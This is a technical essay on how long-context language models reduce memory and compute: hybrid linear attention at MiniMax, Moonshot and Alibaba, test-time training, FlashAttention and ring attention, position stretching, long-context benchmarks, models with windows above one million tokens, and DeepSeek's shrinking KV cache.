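In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes that the earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where the model has to combine several facts in sequence. MiniMax then developed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they missed.

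The software was also immature. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so storing its state in fewer bits is risky. It also complicates speculative decoding, in which a quick draft proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Reusing earlier work is harder too when a new request begins with the same text as a previous one. A server can cut an ordinary cache at any token, but a linear state blends everything read so far, so the server has to save copies of it at chosen points. Sun thought all three problems were solvable.

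MiniMax's detailed numbers come from a different experiment, in which it continued training a full-attention model with sliding windows in some layers. At 32,000 tokens, the changed model and the original both scored 99 on RULER's word-counting task. At 128,000, the changed model scored 72 and the original 90. Sun attributes the drop to retrieval patterns that form early in pretraining and hardly change with later training. If that's right, the result is little evidence about models trained as hybrids from the start.

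MiniMax's reversal is good evidence that short benchmarks can miss what a hybrid model loses. It is weaker evidence against linear attention in general, because MiniMax-Text-01 used an early version without the delta rule. According to its launch announcement for M3, MiniMax returned to a million tokens with that model, this time using sparse attention.

### Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 and the Qwen models

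Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-billion-parameter model that combines KDA with multi-head latent attention (MLA), and compared it with an MLA-only model trained the same way. They report that the hybrid did better on every task they tested, cut the cache by up to 75 percent and decoded up to six times as fast at one million tokens.

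The 75 percent cut follows from using three KDA layers for every MLA layer. Zhang and colleagues found that this ratio gave the best balance of efficiency and accuracy, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) quotes 1.84 milliseconds per output token at one million tokens, compared with 11.48 for MLA. This roughly sixfold speedup is more than the fourfold cut in cache alone would explain, presumably because a smaller cache also lets the server handle more requests in each batch.

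The comparison is fairer than most, but Kimi Linear uses only three billion parameters per token, and MiniMax had seen its deficits only at larger scale. Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a better test of scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion per token and accepts one million tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA.

At launch, Moonshot's product brand, Kimi (2026), ranked K3 below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but above the other models it tested. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 scored 90.4 using the full million-token window without summarising old context. These results make it unlikely that linear layers prevent complex reasoning in large models. They can't rule out a smaller loss, because Moonshot has no version of K3 with full attention in every layer to compare.

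Moonshot also worked on one of the obstacles Sun had listed, writing software for reusing KDA states and releasing it for vLLM, a popular serving program. With the dimensions assumed in the table, one saved copy of K3's state takes as much memory as 8,800 tokens of its cache, so a server can't save one after every token. Reuse still saves customers money, since Kimi charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse earlier work and $3.00 when it can't. It reports that more than 90 percent of input in coding work gets the lower price.

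*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 107 times less memory at one million tokens than a conventional model of the same depth and width. Linear attention accounts for a factor of only 3.9, by reducing the number of growing caches from 93 to 24. Latent attention in those 24 layers accounts for the other factor of about 28. The estimate assumes a latent of 512 numbers, the size DeepSeek uses, because K3's technical report doesn't give the figure.

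In November 2026, Moonshot changed the remaining layers too. K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention and read at most 2,048 tokens each, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. If its indexer keys are as small as those of DeepSeek's V3.2, the model reads about a seventh as much memory per output token as K3 does at one million tokens. As in V3.2, sparse attention doesn't reduce how much the model stores.

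Alibaba took the same approach. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, and Qwen3.8-Next makes the softmax layers sparse. Two developers of large hybrid models have therefore kept the ability to look up individual tokens and reduced the computation it requires.

### Learning the context into the weights

The delta rule can also be interpreted as one step of gradient descent (the method developers use to train models) on the error ‖Sᵀk − v‖². A linear layer is in effect training a tiny model while it reads. Tandon and colleagues, two of them at NVIDIA, extended this idea to the language model's own weights with TTT-E2E, a form of test-time training.

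The model reads through a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it measures how badly it predicted each next token and adjusts its weights:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction errors in block i)

W is the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers, and η is the step size. Those layers also have a second, frozen feed-forward network, which protects what the model learned before. During development, the researchers train the starting weights so that the model predicts well after such updates. This requires gradients of gradients and makes training 3.4 times slower than usual at 8,000 tokens.

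The model predicted text better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It was also 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens on an H100, and 35 times as fast at two million. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, from January 2026, suggests that researchers might find "a basic solution to long context in 2026".

The 35-fold figure measures only speed, and the accuracy tests stop at 128,000 tokens. It also compares TTT-E2E with plain full attention, which DeepSeek's and Moonshot's newest models no longer use. On the passkey test at 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E found the passkey 6 percent of the time, no better than a sliding window alone. When a long random identifier replaced the passkey, TTT-E2E found it 3 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for full attention. Tandon and colleagues accept this weakness because they designed the method to absorb general lessons from a text,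 not every detail. NVIDIA compares the method to a brain and retrieval to a notepad.

Some of the advantage in prediction has little to do with learning from context, since the model was already ahead before its first weight update. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that the lead stays about constant over the first 8,000 tokens, whereas more learning should make it grow. The updates clearly help at greater lengths. Unlike TTT-E2E, a sliding window alone falls further behind full attention as the text gets longer.

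Later work has explored different compromises:

- The *Sleep* paper spends more training steps on the context and reports an advantage that grows as context accumulates.
- *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) improves recall with a more expressive update. Its model still finds hidden items at 16,000 tokens after training on 2,000, but 16,000 is a small fraction of current windows.
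- *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out relevant passages and train on those. It doesn't compress the context, so it may improve accuracy but does nothing for the cache.

Such models are also awkward to serve, because some of their weights differ for each user and can't be shared across a batch. *The Memory Problem*, by AI Central, describes a workaround called Latent Context Compilation, which turns a long text into one-sixteenth as many "buffer tokens" that an unchanged model can read. In early 2026, AI Central found that no method of this kind had yet become established.

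### Why the hybrids stop at one million tokens

Fixed-size memories have not made windows longer than one million tokens standard among leading models. K3 has the same size window as V4-Pro, which has no linear layers, and MiniMax gave up its four-million-token window along with the hybrid design. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may use linear layers without saying so, but their flagships also have windows of about one million tokens.

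Memory capacity probably isn't keeping K3 there. By the estimate above, ten million tokens would take 246 GB, which fits on one Rubin GPU. Moonshot would also have to train the model at that length and show that 24 layers can still find the right details.

Hybrids can cut memory use by three quarters, which equals a little over four years of growth in HBM per GPU. That is large enough to count as an algorithmic unlock, and it did make a longer window practical for MiniMax-Text-01 for a while. But the saving can be made only once, and going from one full-attention layer in four to one in eight would only halve memory use again. To stop memory use from growing with context length, a model would need a fixed-size memory that can recall arbitrary details from millions of tokens. On the published tests, models without any full-attention layers fail at this well below one million tokens.

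## Systems with windows above one million tokens and how well they use them

Several developers have built models that accept more than one million tokens, but few have sold access to the full length or shown that their models use it well. Besides fitting the cache in memory, developers have to train the model on long inputs, which raises separate problems.

### Fitting long sequences into memory

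FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the full table of attention scores, which for one million tokens would take up 2 TB per head at two bytes per score. The chip goes through the keys and values in blocks that fit in its small, fast on-chip memory. For each query it keeps the highest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a running weighted sum of values (o). For a new block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates all three:

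m′ = max(m, highest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′) vⱼ

After the last block, o / ℓ equals the result of ordinary softmax attention.

Training also requires storing intermediate results for every token in every layer, which soon exceeds one chip's memory. Ring attention, which Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel proposed in 2023, splits a sequence across many chips. Each chip keeps the queries for its own stretch of text and passes keys and values to the next chip in the ring. After a full round, each chip has compared its queries with every key. A chip can process the blocks of keys and values in any order because the order doesn't change FlashAttention's final totals.

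This costs little time if the next block arrives before the chip has finished with the current one. With c tokens per chip, g query heads for each KV head and two bytes per number, a chip performs about c × g operations for each byte it receives. The condition is therefore

c × g ≥ operations per second / bytes received per second

For a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second and receives 50 GB/s, the number of tokens per chip multiplied by the number of query heads per KV head must be at least 20,000. Llama 3.1 405B has 16 query heads per KV head, so 1,250 tokens per chip would be enough. Developers can then lengthen the sequence by adding chips, but with ten times as many tokens on ten times as many chips, each chip has ten times as much attention to compute.

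In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues report training SubQ 1.1 Small, a model from the Miami startup Subquadratic, on sequences of up to two million tokens. They needed ring attention only above that length. For shorter sequences, they split each sequence within one server and moved some data to CPU memory as the sequences grew. From about eight million tokens, some numbers became too small for the 16-bit format.

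### Stretching positions and training on long documents

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) causes trouble when a text is longer than those in training. It treats a query or key of d numbers as d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at a different speed. In the original version, pair i at position m turns by

angle = m × 10,000^(−2i/d)

If d is 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. In training sequences of 4,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by no more than about 26 degrees. At 128,000 tokens it has made more than two full turns, so the model has to process angles that did not occur in training.

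The simplest remedy is to divide every position by a stretch factor s. With s = 32, position 128,000 gets the angles of position 4,000. But this also slows the fast pairs, which help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN, published by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues in 2023, treats the pairs differently:

new angle = old angle × (γᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) / s)

γ is 1 for the fastest pairs, which leaves them unchanged, and 0 for the slowest, which stretches them fully. The pairs in between get a mixture of the two.

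The model then needs training at the new length. Ramirez and colleagues began with an open model that had a window of 262,000 tokens and extended it to 512,000, one million and two million, applying YaRN each time. Between extensions they trained it on long text, roughly one trillion tokens in total, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). The text consisted of books, long documents and code repositories, plus shorter documents joined to fill a sequence.

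The size of this late stage varies a lot, from about 4 percent of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3 to about a quarter of the training tokens for V4.1-Flash.

With full attention, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about six times as much compute per token on million-token sequences as on short ones, and about 50 times as much on ten-million-token sequences. Patel asked Amodei whether longer sequences would mean fewer training samples for the same compute, but then moved on to another question.

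Suitable text is also scarce. A ten-million-token sequence would take a hundred novels the length of the first Harry Potter book. Joining unrelated books gives the model little reason to look back millions of tokens. Even in a single long text, most pairs of tokens are fairly close together. In a sequence of n tokens, the share of pairs more than x × n tokens apart is

(1 − x)²

Only a quarter of token pairs are more than half the sequence apart, and 1 percent are more than nine tenths apart, so a model is trained much less on the longest distances. This may help explain why Llama 3 could effectively use only half of its 128,000-token window, a 2024 result that Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, cites in his notes on long contexts.

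FlashAttention comes closest to a single invention, because it removed the quadratic memory cost in one step without changing the model's output. Ring attention is also a single idea, but it relies on the same block-by-block calculation, and developers have other ways to split a sequence. Position rescaling developed through several small refinements in 2023, and training recipes have improved gradually since. In 2025, for example, Xu, Ping and colleagues published a recipe for extending models' context windows from 128,000 tokens to four million. A developer who wants to train at several million tokens today doesn't need a new method, although the compute may be hard to afford.

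### Needles, similar passages and stories

In the most common long-context test, the model answers a question about one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long unrelated text. The test is easy to score at any length, but the question often repeats the needle's wording, so the model can succeed by matching words.

Harder tests remove that shortcut. In one NoLiMa question, the model has to identify which character has been to Helsinki. The only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to connect the museum to Helsinki. In MRCR, the model has to pick the right passage from two, four or eight similar ones, depending on the version. Fiction.liveBench has questions about the plot of a story. RULER's 13 tasks include retrieval, counting and following a chain of variables.

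Many of these tests don't isolate the effect of length. A longer input may also contain more story characters or more passages that resemble each other, which makes the task harder, so a lower score doesn't show that length caused the drop. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) avoided this by keeping the question and the needle fixed and adding only irrelevant text.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Its needle tests placed a fact, the needle, at eleven positions in inputs of eight lengths. Accuracy fell as the input grew in every experiment, even on simple tasks. It fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. The stronger models could answer the same questions in short texts, so the questions themselves weren't too hard.

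In another experiment, Chroma asked models to find the best writing advice from a college classmate in a text that also contained distractors, such as advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer inputs. Claude models tended to respond that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The position of the correct sentence made no notable difference, although earlier research had found that models overlook facts in the middle of a text.

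Chroma benefits from this conclusion because it makes a database for retrieval, the main alternative to a long window. But its tests are carefully designed, and it published the code. The bigger limitation is that the tests date from July 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

A high MRCR score can also mislead developers. Ramirez and colleagues found that early versions of SubQ 1.1 Small did well on MRCR, but those with the best scores were often worse at working with code repositories, contracts and collections of documents. RULER scores tracked those abilities better. This evidence is informal because team members did the scoring. Subquadratic also has a reason to play down MRCR, because its production model did much worse on it than its research model did.

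### Epoch AI's 80 percent length

Epoch AI estimated each model's usable length from two benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench and the two-passage version of MRCR. For each benchmark, it fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crossed 80 percent. It then averaged the two lengths.

By this measure, the usable length of the leading models rose more than 250-fold in nine months, much faster than their windows grew. The fitted growth rate is 3,000x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 200x to 20,000x.

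| Model | Release | Window | 80 percent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 128,000 | 687 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 1,000,000 | 18,442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8k setting | May 2025 | 1,000,000 | 141,892 |
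| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,611 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 8k setting | May 2025 | 200,000 | 13,533 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

Window length was a poor guide to usable length. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and o3 had 52 times the usable length of GPT-4.1 with one-fifth of the window.

The 250-fold figure is not robust. The best individual score rose 128-fold over the period, but only 21-fold without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version's estimate also depends on extrapolating past 192,000 tokens, where a small error in the slope changes the result several-fold. For example, a model that scores 85 percent at 192,000 tokens would reach 80 percent at about 1.1 million tokens if it lost two points each time the input doubled, but at 6.1 million if it lost one.

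Epoch AI's table also has two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one experimental and one preview. They are probably the same model, but their usable lengths are 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. Missing data may explain part of this ninefold difference. When a model had a score on only one of the tests, Epoch AI estimated the other from a weak correlation between them (R² = 0.37). Only 30 models had scores on both.

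Usable length clearly grew between late 2024 and mid-2025, probably by more than tenfold, but the data don't support a more precise estimate of the rate. Epoch AI warned that its measure is far from a complete test of long-context ability.

### Ten million tokens at Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 with a standard window of 128,000 tokens. It also offered a limited preview of one million tokens and reported research results at ten million (Willison, 2024). Gartenberg (2024), in the Google article *What is a long context window?*, called the long window one of the model's innovations. Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts model, but Google has not published how its attention worked. In its technical report, Google reported retrieval above 99 percent on needle-in-a-haystack tests up to at least ten million tokens.

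According to Epoch AI, Google withheld the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. The model's price is consistent with that explanation. At $7 per million input tokens, a request that filled the ten-million-token window would have cost a customer $70, even if Google's costs had grown only in proportion to length.

Google's experience suggests that it could already build the window and that cost was the immediate obstacle. But a needle test is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder work. Epoch AI estimates that a later version of the same model has a usable context of 6,855 tokens, less than a thousandth of the length at which Google's research version found needles almost perfectly.

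Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout for download, so it could advertise a ten-million-token context window without having to serve inputs that long at a set price. Meta trained the model on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Some of the model's layers use no position encoding, which was supposed to help it handle sequences forty times longer.

In Epoch AI's data, Scout's usable length is far shorter than the length Meta trained it on, and the older Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better. Scout was weak at these tasks even on short texts, so its poor score is not a test of Amodei's point that models get worse when developers serve them beyond their training length.

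### Magic's hundred million tokens

The startup Magic announced LTM-2-mini in August 2024, with a window of 100 million tokens, enough for about 10 million lines of code. Willison quotes Magic as saying that decoding with its method at that length took about a thousandth of the compute that attention takes in Llama 3.1 405B. Magic also said that one user's context needed only "a small fraction" of an H100's memory.

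If Magic's statement is accurate, the design was years ahead of published ones. Even if a 100-million-token context filled an H100's memory, it would take only 800 bytes per token, less than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needed two years later. Using a tenth of that memory would mean 80 bytes per token, which suggests a fixed-size memory or very heavy compression. The speed claim is less extreme, because a thousandth of Llama's attention work per token at 100 million tokens is what Llama does per token at 100,000.

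Magic evaluated LTM-2-mini on HashHop, its own test, in which a model follows links between random strings of characters. The model can't use meaning to guess the links, but the test doesn't show whether it can understand a large program. LTM-2-mini isn't among the 123 models in Epoch AI's data up to June 2025, and there is no public sign that Magic ever sold access to it. Because nobody outside Magic seems to have been able to use it, it shows at most that somebody could build a prototype, which isn't enough to count as an algorithmic breakthrough.

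### Two- to twelve-million-token models since 2025

MiniMax-Text-01 processed inputs of up to four million tokens in January 2025, and xAI offered customers a two-million-token window with Grok 4 Fast that September. Two startups exceeded these lengths in 2026.

Subquadratic launched publicly in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding. Its claims were so bold that some people compared it with Theranos, the failed blood-testing startup, but independent tests later supported much of what it had said, according to The Next Web.

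SubQ 1.1 Small uses a form of sparse attention that Subquadratic calls SSA. Ramirez and colleagues deliberately leave out how it selects tokens, but say that the computation for every step, including selection, grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At 12 million tokens, the model attends to 0.13 percent of token pairs, or about 16,000 tokens for each query. The 64.5-fold saving they report at one million tokens implies almost the same number. The model therefore attends to a fixed number of tokens per query, as DeepSeek's V3.2 does, but about eight times as many.

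The larger difference is in the selection step. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that in a design like V3.2, the indexer needs 16 times as much computation as the attention it selects tokens for during a one-million-token prefill, and 190 times as much at 12 million. If SSA avoids this growth, it solves the problem that makes very long prefills compute-intensive even with DeepSeek's methods. On an H100, one SSA layer took 0.97 seconds to process a million tokens, compared with 54 seconds for FlashAttention-2.

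Pokee AI's Isaac model has 28 billion parameters. Zhu, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Pokee-Isaac 28B* as "non-decoder-only", which suggests that a separate part of the network reads the input. Some of Isaac's weights come from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

Isaac accepts ten million tokens on one B200 GPU with at most 192 GB of memory. If everything stays in that memory, the model can store no more than about 19,000 bytes per token, a small fraction of the half megabyte per token that Llama 3.1 405B stores. It processes up to 137,200 input tokens per second, so a full window takes at least 73 seconds. Output speed stays near 335 tokens per second at any context length, so the model can't be rereading a full, growing cache for each token.

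The table shows the two models' accuracy, in percent, at the lengths that their developers tested.

| Input length | SubQ 1.1 Small, one needle | Isaac, RULER | Isaac, MRCR with eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | not reported | 96.9 | 60.7 |
| 512,000 | not reported | 96.7 | 74.3 |
| 1 million | 100 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 million | 100 | 95.8 | not reported |
| 4 million | not reported | 96.7 | not reported |
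| 6 million | 98 | not reported | not reported |
| 10 million | not reported | 93.3 | not reported |
| 12 million | 98 | not reported | not reported |

SubQ missed one needle in 50 samples at 12 million tokens. It scored 99.1 percent across all 13 RULER tasks, but only at 128,000 tokens. Its errors there were mostly in word-counting tasks, which require broad coverage of the text. The company Appen verified the benchmark results, which makes them more credible but doesn't make the needle test any harder.

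Isaac's RULER score at ten million tokens is better evidence, because it covers retrieval, tracing chains of variables, and counting. At one million tokens and above, Zhu and colleagues dropped one counting task that doesn't work at such lengths and averaged the other twelve, with ten samples each. The fall from 95.0 to 93.3 percent is a difference of two answers out of 120, so they could easily have missed a real decline of a few points. Their zeros for rival models at two million tokens and beyond mean little, because they counted any input longer than a model's window as a failure.

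On MRCR, Isaac scored higher at 512,000 tokens than at 256,000, which suggests the scores are very noisy. Pokee AI's product page gives 36.8 percent at one million tokens instead of 50.0.

Isaac's list price is $0.15 per million input tokens, so filling its window would cost $1.50. Subquadratic gave SubQ 1.1 Small only to selected partners in June and planned models with windows of 2 to 12 million tokens for later in the year. In autumn the model was still in early access, according to Subquadratic's *SubQ Snap 1.1*. Snap, the product the company was selling openly, chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text and has a window of 384,000 tokens.

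Isaac is the strongest example of a ten-million-token window at a low price. But it is a small model, and Zhu and colleagues compared it with large developers' cheaper models, not their flagships. Customers who need the best reasoning still have to choose between a model that reasons better and one with a longer window.

### Scores at one million tokens in 2026

Most public scores at one million tokens are for models from the first half of 2026. There don't seem to be comparable scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The table lists results on MRCR v2, the current version of the test, for models with windows of about one million tokens or more.

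| Model | MRCR v2 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SubQ, research model | 83 | Subquadratic |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | Subquadratic |
| SubQ 1M-Preview, production model | 65.9 | Subquadratic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | Subquadratic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3 | Subquadratic |
| Isaac | 50.0 or 36.8 | Pokee AI |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | Pokee AI |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 | Pokee AI |

The first five scores come from Subquadratic's launch announcement and the last three from Pokee AI's tests, so the two groups aren't comparable. Scores depend heavily on the setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3 in Subquadratic's comparison, but 76.3 when DeepSeek ran MRCR at one million tokens. The two tests may have differed in the number of similar passages, the scoring or the reasoning settings.

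The gap between SubQ's research and production models also shows that a developer can report its best internal model's results at a long context length and then sell a noticeably weaker model.

A failed request can also be mistaken for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.4 percent on RULER at 512,000 tokens and zero at one million, where the input overflowed its window. Overflow may also have lowered its MRCR score at one million tokens, which was 5.0. But Luna scored only 17.3 on MRCR at 512,000 tokens, so it was already bad at telling similar passages apart when the input fit in its window.

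By 2026, some models could retrieve information from a million tokens fairly reliably, but many could not. Even strong models may fail when the text contains many similar passages. Developers who sell a one-million-token window still have a lot to gain from improving accuracy within it.

### Training, architecture and accuracy past one million

Amodei's point about training length fits some of the evidence. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's MRCR scores fall sharply beyond its training length of 256,000 tokens, but SubQ 1.1 Small found needles at six times its longest training length. A model may still be able to find one distinctive sentence at lengths where it can no longer tell similar passages apart.

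The explanation is also incomplete, because accuracy declines even within the training length. Chroma saw accuracy fall at lengths well inside the models' windows. In Vending-Bench, a test cited by Epoch AI in which a model runs a vending machine business, some models went off track and lost large sums long before their windows were full. Users who find that a model keeps returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation also start a new one.

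More or better training seems to fix much of this. In more than a hundred experiments, Ramirez and colleagues found that the amount of long-context pretraining was the most consistent predictor of better retrieval, and that extra training at the end could not replace it. They didn't try the same recipe on other architectures, which might respond differently.

Reasoning also helps models use long contexts. In Epoch AI's data, the usable context of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was five to eight times as long with the 8k setting, which presumably gave them 8,000 tokens to reason in, even though their architectures and context windows stayed the same. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning on complete long tasks could make models more coherent over long contexts.

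Architecture still matters. Models that rely on fixed-size memories and sliding windows lose details that no amount of reasoning can recover. Full attention keeps every detail but spreads its weights over more tokens as the text grows. Suppose the right token's score exceeds all the others by Δ. Its share of the attention among n tokens is then

share = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

The right token gets half the weight when its score lead, Δ, is about ln n, which is 13.8 at one million tokens and 16.1 at ten million. The required lead grows slowly, so a model can plausibly learn it from long training sequences. Similar passages are a bigger problem because they score nearly as high as the right passage, and a longer text usually contains more of them. Sparse attention reduces n to the number of selected tokens, which may be why Qwen's sparse model did better than the dense one at one million tokens,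 but it still has to select the right tokens.

Some questions can't be answered by finding a single passage. Lockwood gives the example of asking for the most important theme in a whole conversation, and cites research on limits to how much information each token can carry forward. Attention may handle such questions poorly at any context length. A model can work around this by reasoning through the text in steps, but that takes more output and more time.

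For models that keep an entry for distant text, training is probably the main limit on accuracy up to a few million tokens. SubQ, Isaac and Google's research version all retrieved well at ten million tokens or more, so attention does not prevent retrieval at that length. Whether a model can reason over ten million tokens is much less certain, because the published tests at that length consist almost entirely of finding planted facts, following short chains and counting words.

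## Whether the cost of context fell in jumps or steadily

DeepSeek has published the attention design of every generation of its models since 2023, so its record is the best available measure of how the resources needed for context have changed. Its first large model stored 389,120 bytes per token. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September 2026, stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less.

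The table's figures are calculated from the models' published dimensions. One column assumes 16 bits per number for every model, so the differences reflect only the designs. The next column gives the smaller size where DeepSeek reported storing fewer bits per number.

| Model | Released | Main change to the cache | Bytes per token at 16 bits | Bytes per token in fewer bits | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
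| DeepSeek 67B (V1) | November 2023 | grouped-query attention | 389,120 | not reported | 4,000 |
| V2 | May 2024 | latent attention | 69,120 | 25,920 | 128,000 |
| V3 | December 2024 | none | 70,272 | not reported | 128,000 |
| V3.2, experimental version | September 2025 | indexer keys for sparse attention | 85,888 | 46,848 | 128,000 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | merged tokens | 6,880 | about 3,500 | 1,000,000 |
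| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | caches shared between layers | 3,200 | 890 | 1,000,000 |

Developers of the serving program vLLM similarly estimated that, at 16 bits, the cache for one million tokens takes 83.9 GiB for a design like V3.2's and 9.62 GiB for V4. The V4 figure matches the dimensions of V4-Pro, the larger model. V4-Pro's design therefore cut the cache 8.7-fold before any saving from storing fewer bits. V4-Flash's cut is larger, at 12.5-fold, because it also has fewer layers.

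### Where the 437-fold reduction came from

Comparing the first and last models directly splits the reduction into six factors.

| Change from V1 to V4.1-Flash | V1 | V4.1-Flash | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Fewer layers with their own full-context cache | all 40 | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Merging neighbouring tokens | 4 entries per token | 2.5 entries per token | 1.6 |
| Fewer numbers per entry | 2,048 | 512 | 4 |
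| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Adding indexer keys | 288 bytes per entry | 356 bytes per entry | 0.8 |
| Total | 389,120 bytes | 890 bytes | 437 |

No single change dominates. The other changes would have cut the cache 44-fold even without the tenfold saving from layers that have no full-context cache of their own. Using fewer layers and fewer bits cut it about eightfold, and neither required a new kind of attention.

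The table also doesn't show that DeepSeek changed its method. V4 shrank the cache mainly by merging tokens, which cut the number of entries about eightfold. Five months later, DeepSeek gave up most of that merging and got a larger reduction by sharing caches between layers. Merging had looked like a breakthrough in April, but it contributed a factor of only 1.6 to the September model. DeepSeek evidently had more than one way to make a cache this small.

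### The size and timing of the steps

DeepSeek cut the cost of context in three releases. The last column below shows how long HBM per GPU would take to grow by the same factor at its recent rate of about 1.38x a year.

| Step | Time between releases | Cut at 16 bits | Equivalent growth in HBM per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V2 | 5 months | 5.6-fold | 5.4 years |
| V2 to V4-Flash | 2 years | 10-fold | 7.2 years |
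| V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | 5 months | 2.2-fold | 2.4 years |

Storing fewer bits made the last reduction nearly fourfold in practice, equal to about four years of hardware growth. Between V2 and V4, the cache, measured at 16 bits, grew by a quarter because V3 had one more layer and V3.2 added indexer keys.

A constant-rate trend line from V1 to V4.1-Flash has cache memory per token falling 5.6-fold a year at 16 bits. Just before V4's release, the line put the cache at about 6,200 bytes per token, but V3.2 needed 85,888, fourteen times as much. Just after the release, the line was within 12 percent of V4-Flash. Even though it was drawn with hindsight from both endpoints, the line would have misled anyone who relied on it in early 2026.

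Hardware growth was much smoother. Nvidia's top data-centre GPU had 16 GB of memory in 2017, and Rubin has 288 GB, an 18-fold increase over nine years. That is about 1.38x a year, the same rate as since the H100.

Over the same nine years, the saving from better cache designs depends heavily on which models are compared. With the multi-head attention of 2017, a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each would store 2.6 MB per token. Kimi K3 needs about 1/100 of that, if its latent has the size assumed earlier, and V4.1-Flash needs about 1/3,000. In both cases, design has reduced the cost of context much more than hardware has.

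But nobody ran a model of that size in 2017. The largest transformer in the original paper had six decoder layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so it needed about 25 KB per generated token at 16 bits. Kimi K3 stores roughly the same amount, while GPT-3, released between the two, needed 4.7 MB. Growth in model size has therefore offset much of the hundredfold saving from better design, so a leading model's cache per token has not shrunk by that factor since 2017.

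### Evidence for jumps and for a steady trend

Latent attention and merging each cut DeepSeek's cache by more than hardware improvements could have in the same period. In March 2026, explaining how DeepSeek could offer a million tokens cheaply would have required knowing about V4, and extending the trend of the previous two years would not have helped. This is good evidence that context gets cheaper through algorithmic breakthroughs.

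New designs also spread faster now. In early 2025, many months after V2's release, Ji and colleagues still lacked software for running latent attention across several chips. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving program SGLang, supported running and training V4 on the day the model launched. When many companies can adopt a design at once, costs fall more suddenly.

The case for a steady trend is that large cuts have been frequent and that different methods can produce them. DeepSeek made three in under three years, and Moonshot AI used a different method, combining linear and latent attention, to get a cache about a hundred times smaller than a conventional one. If DeepSeek had never thought of merging tokens, it would probably have used another method within a year or two. If several methods would work, a forecaster doesn't need to know which will come next.

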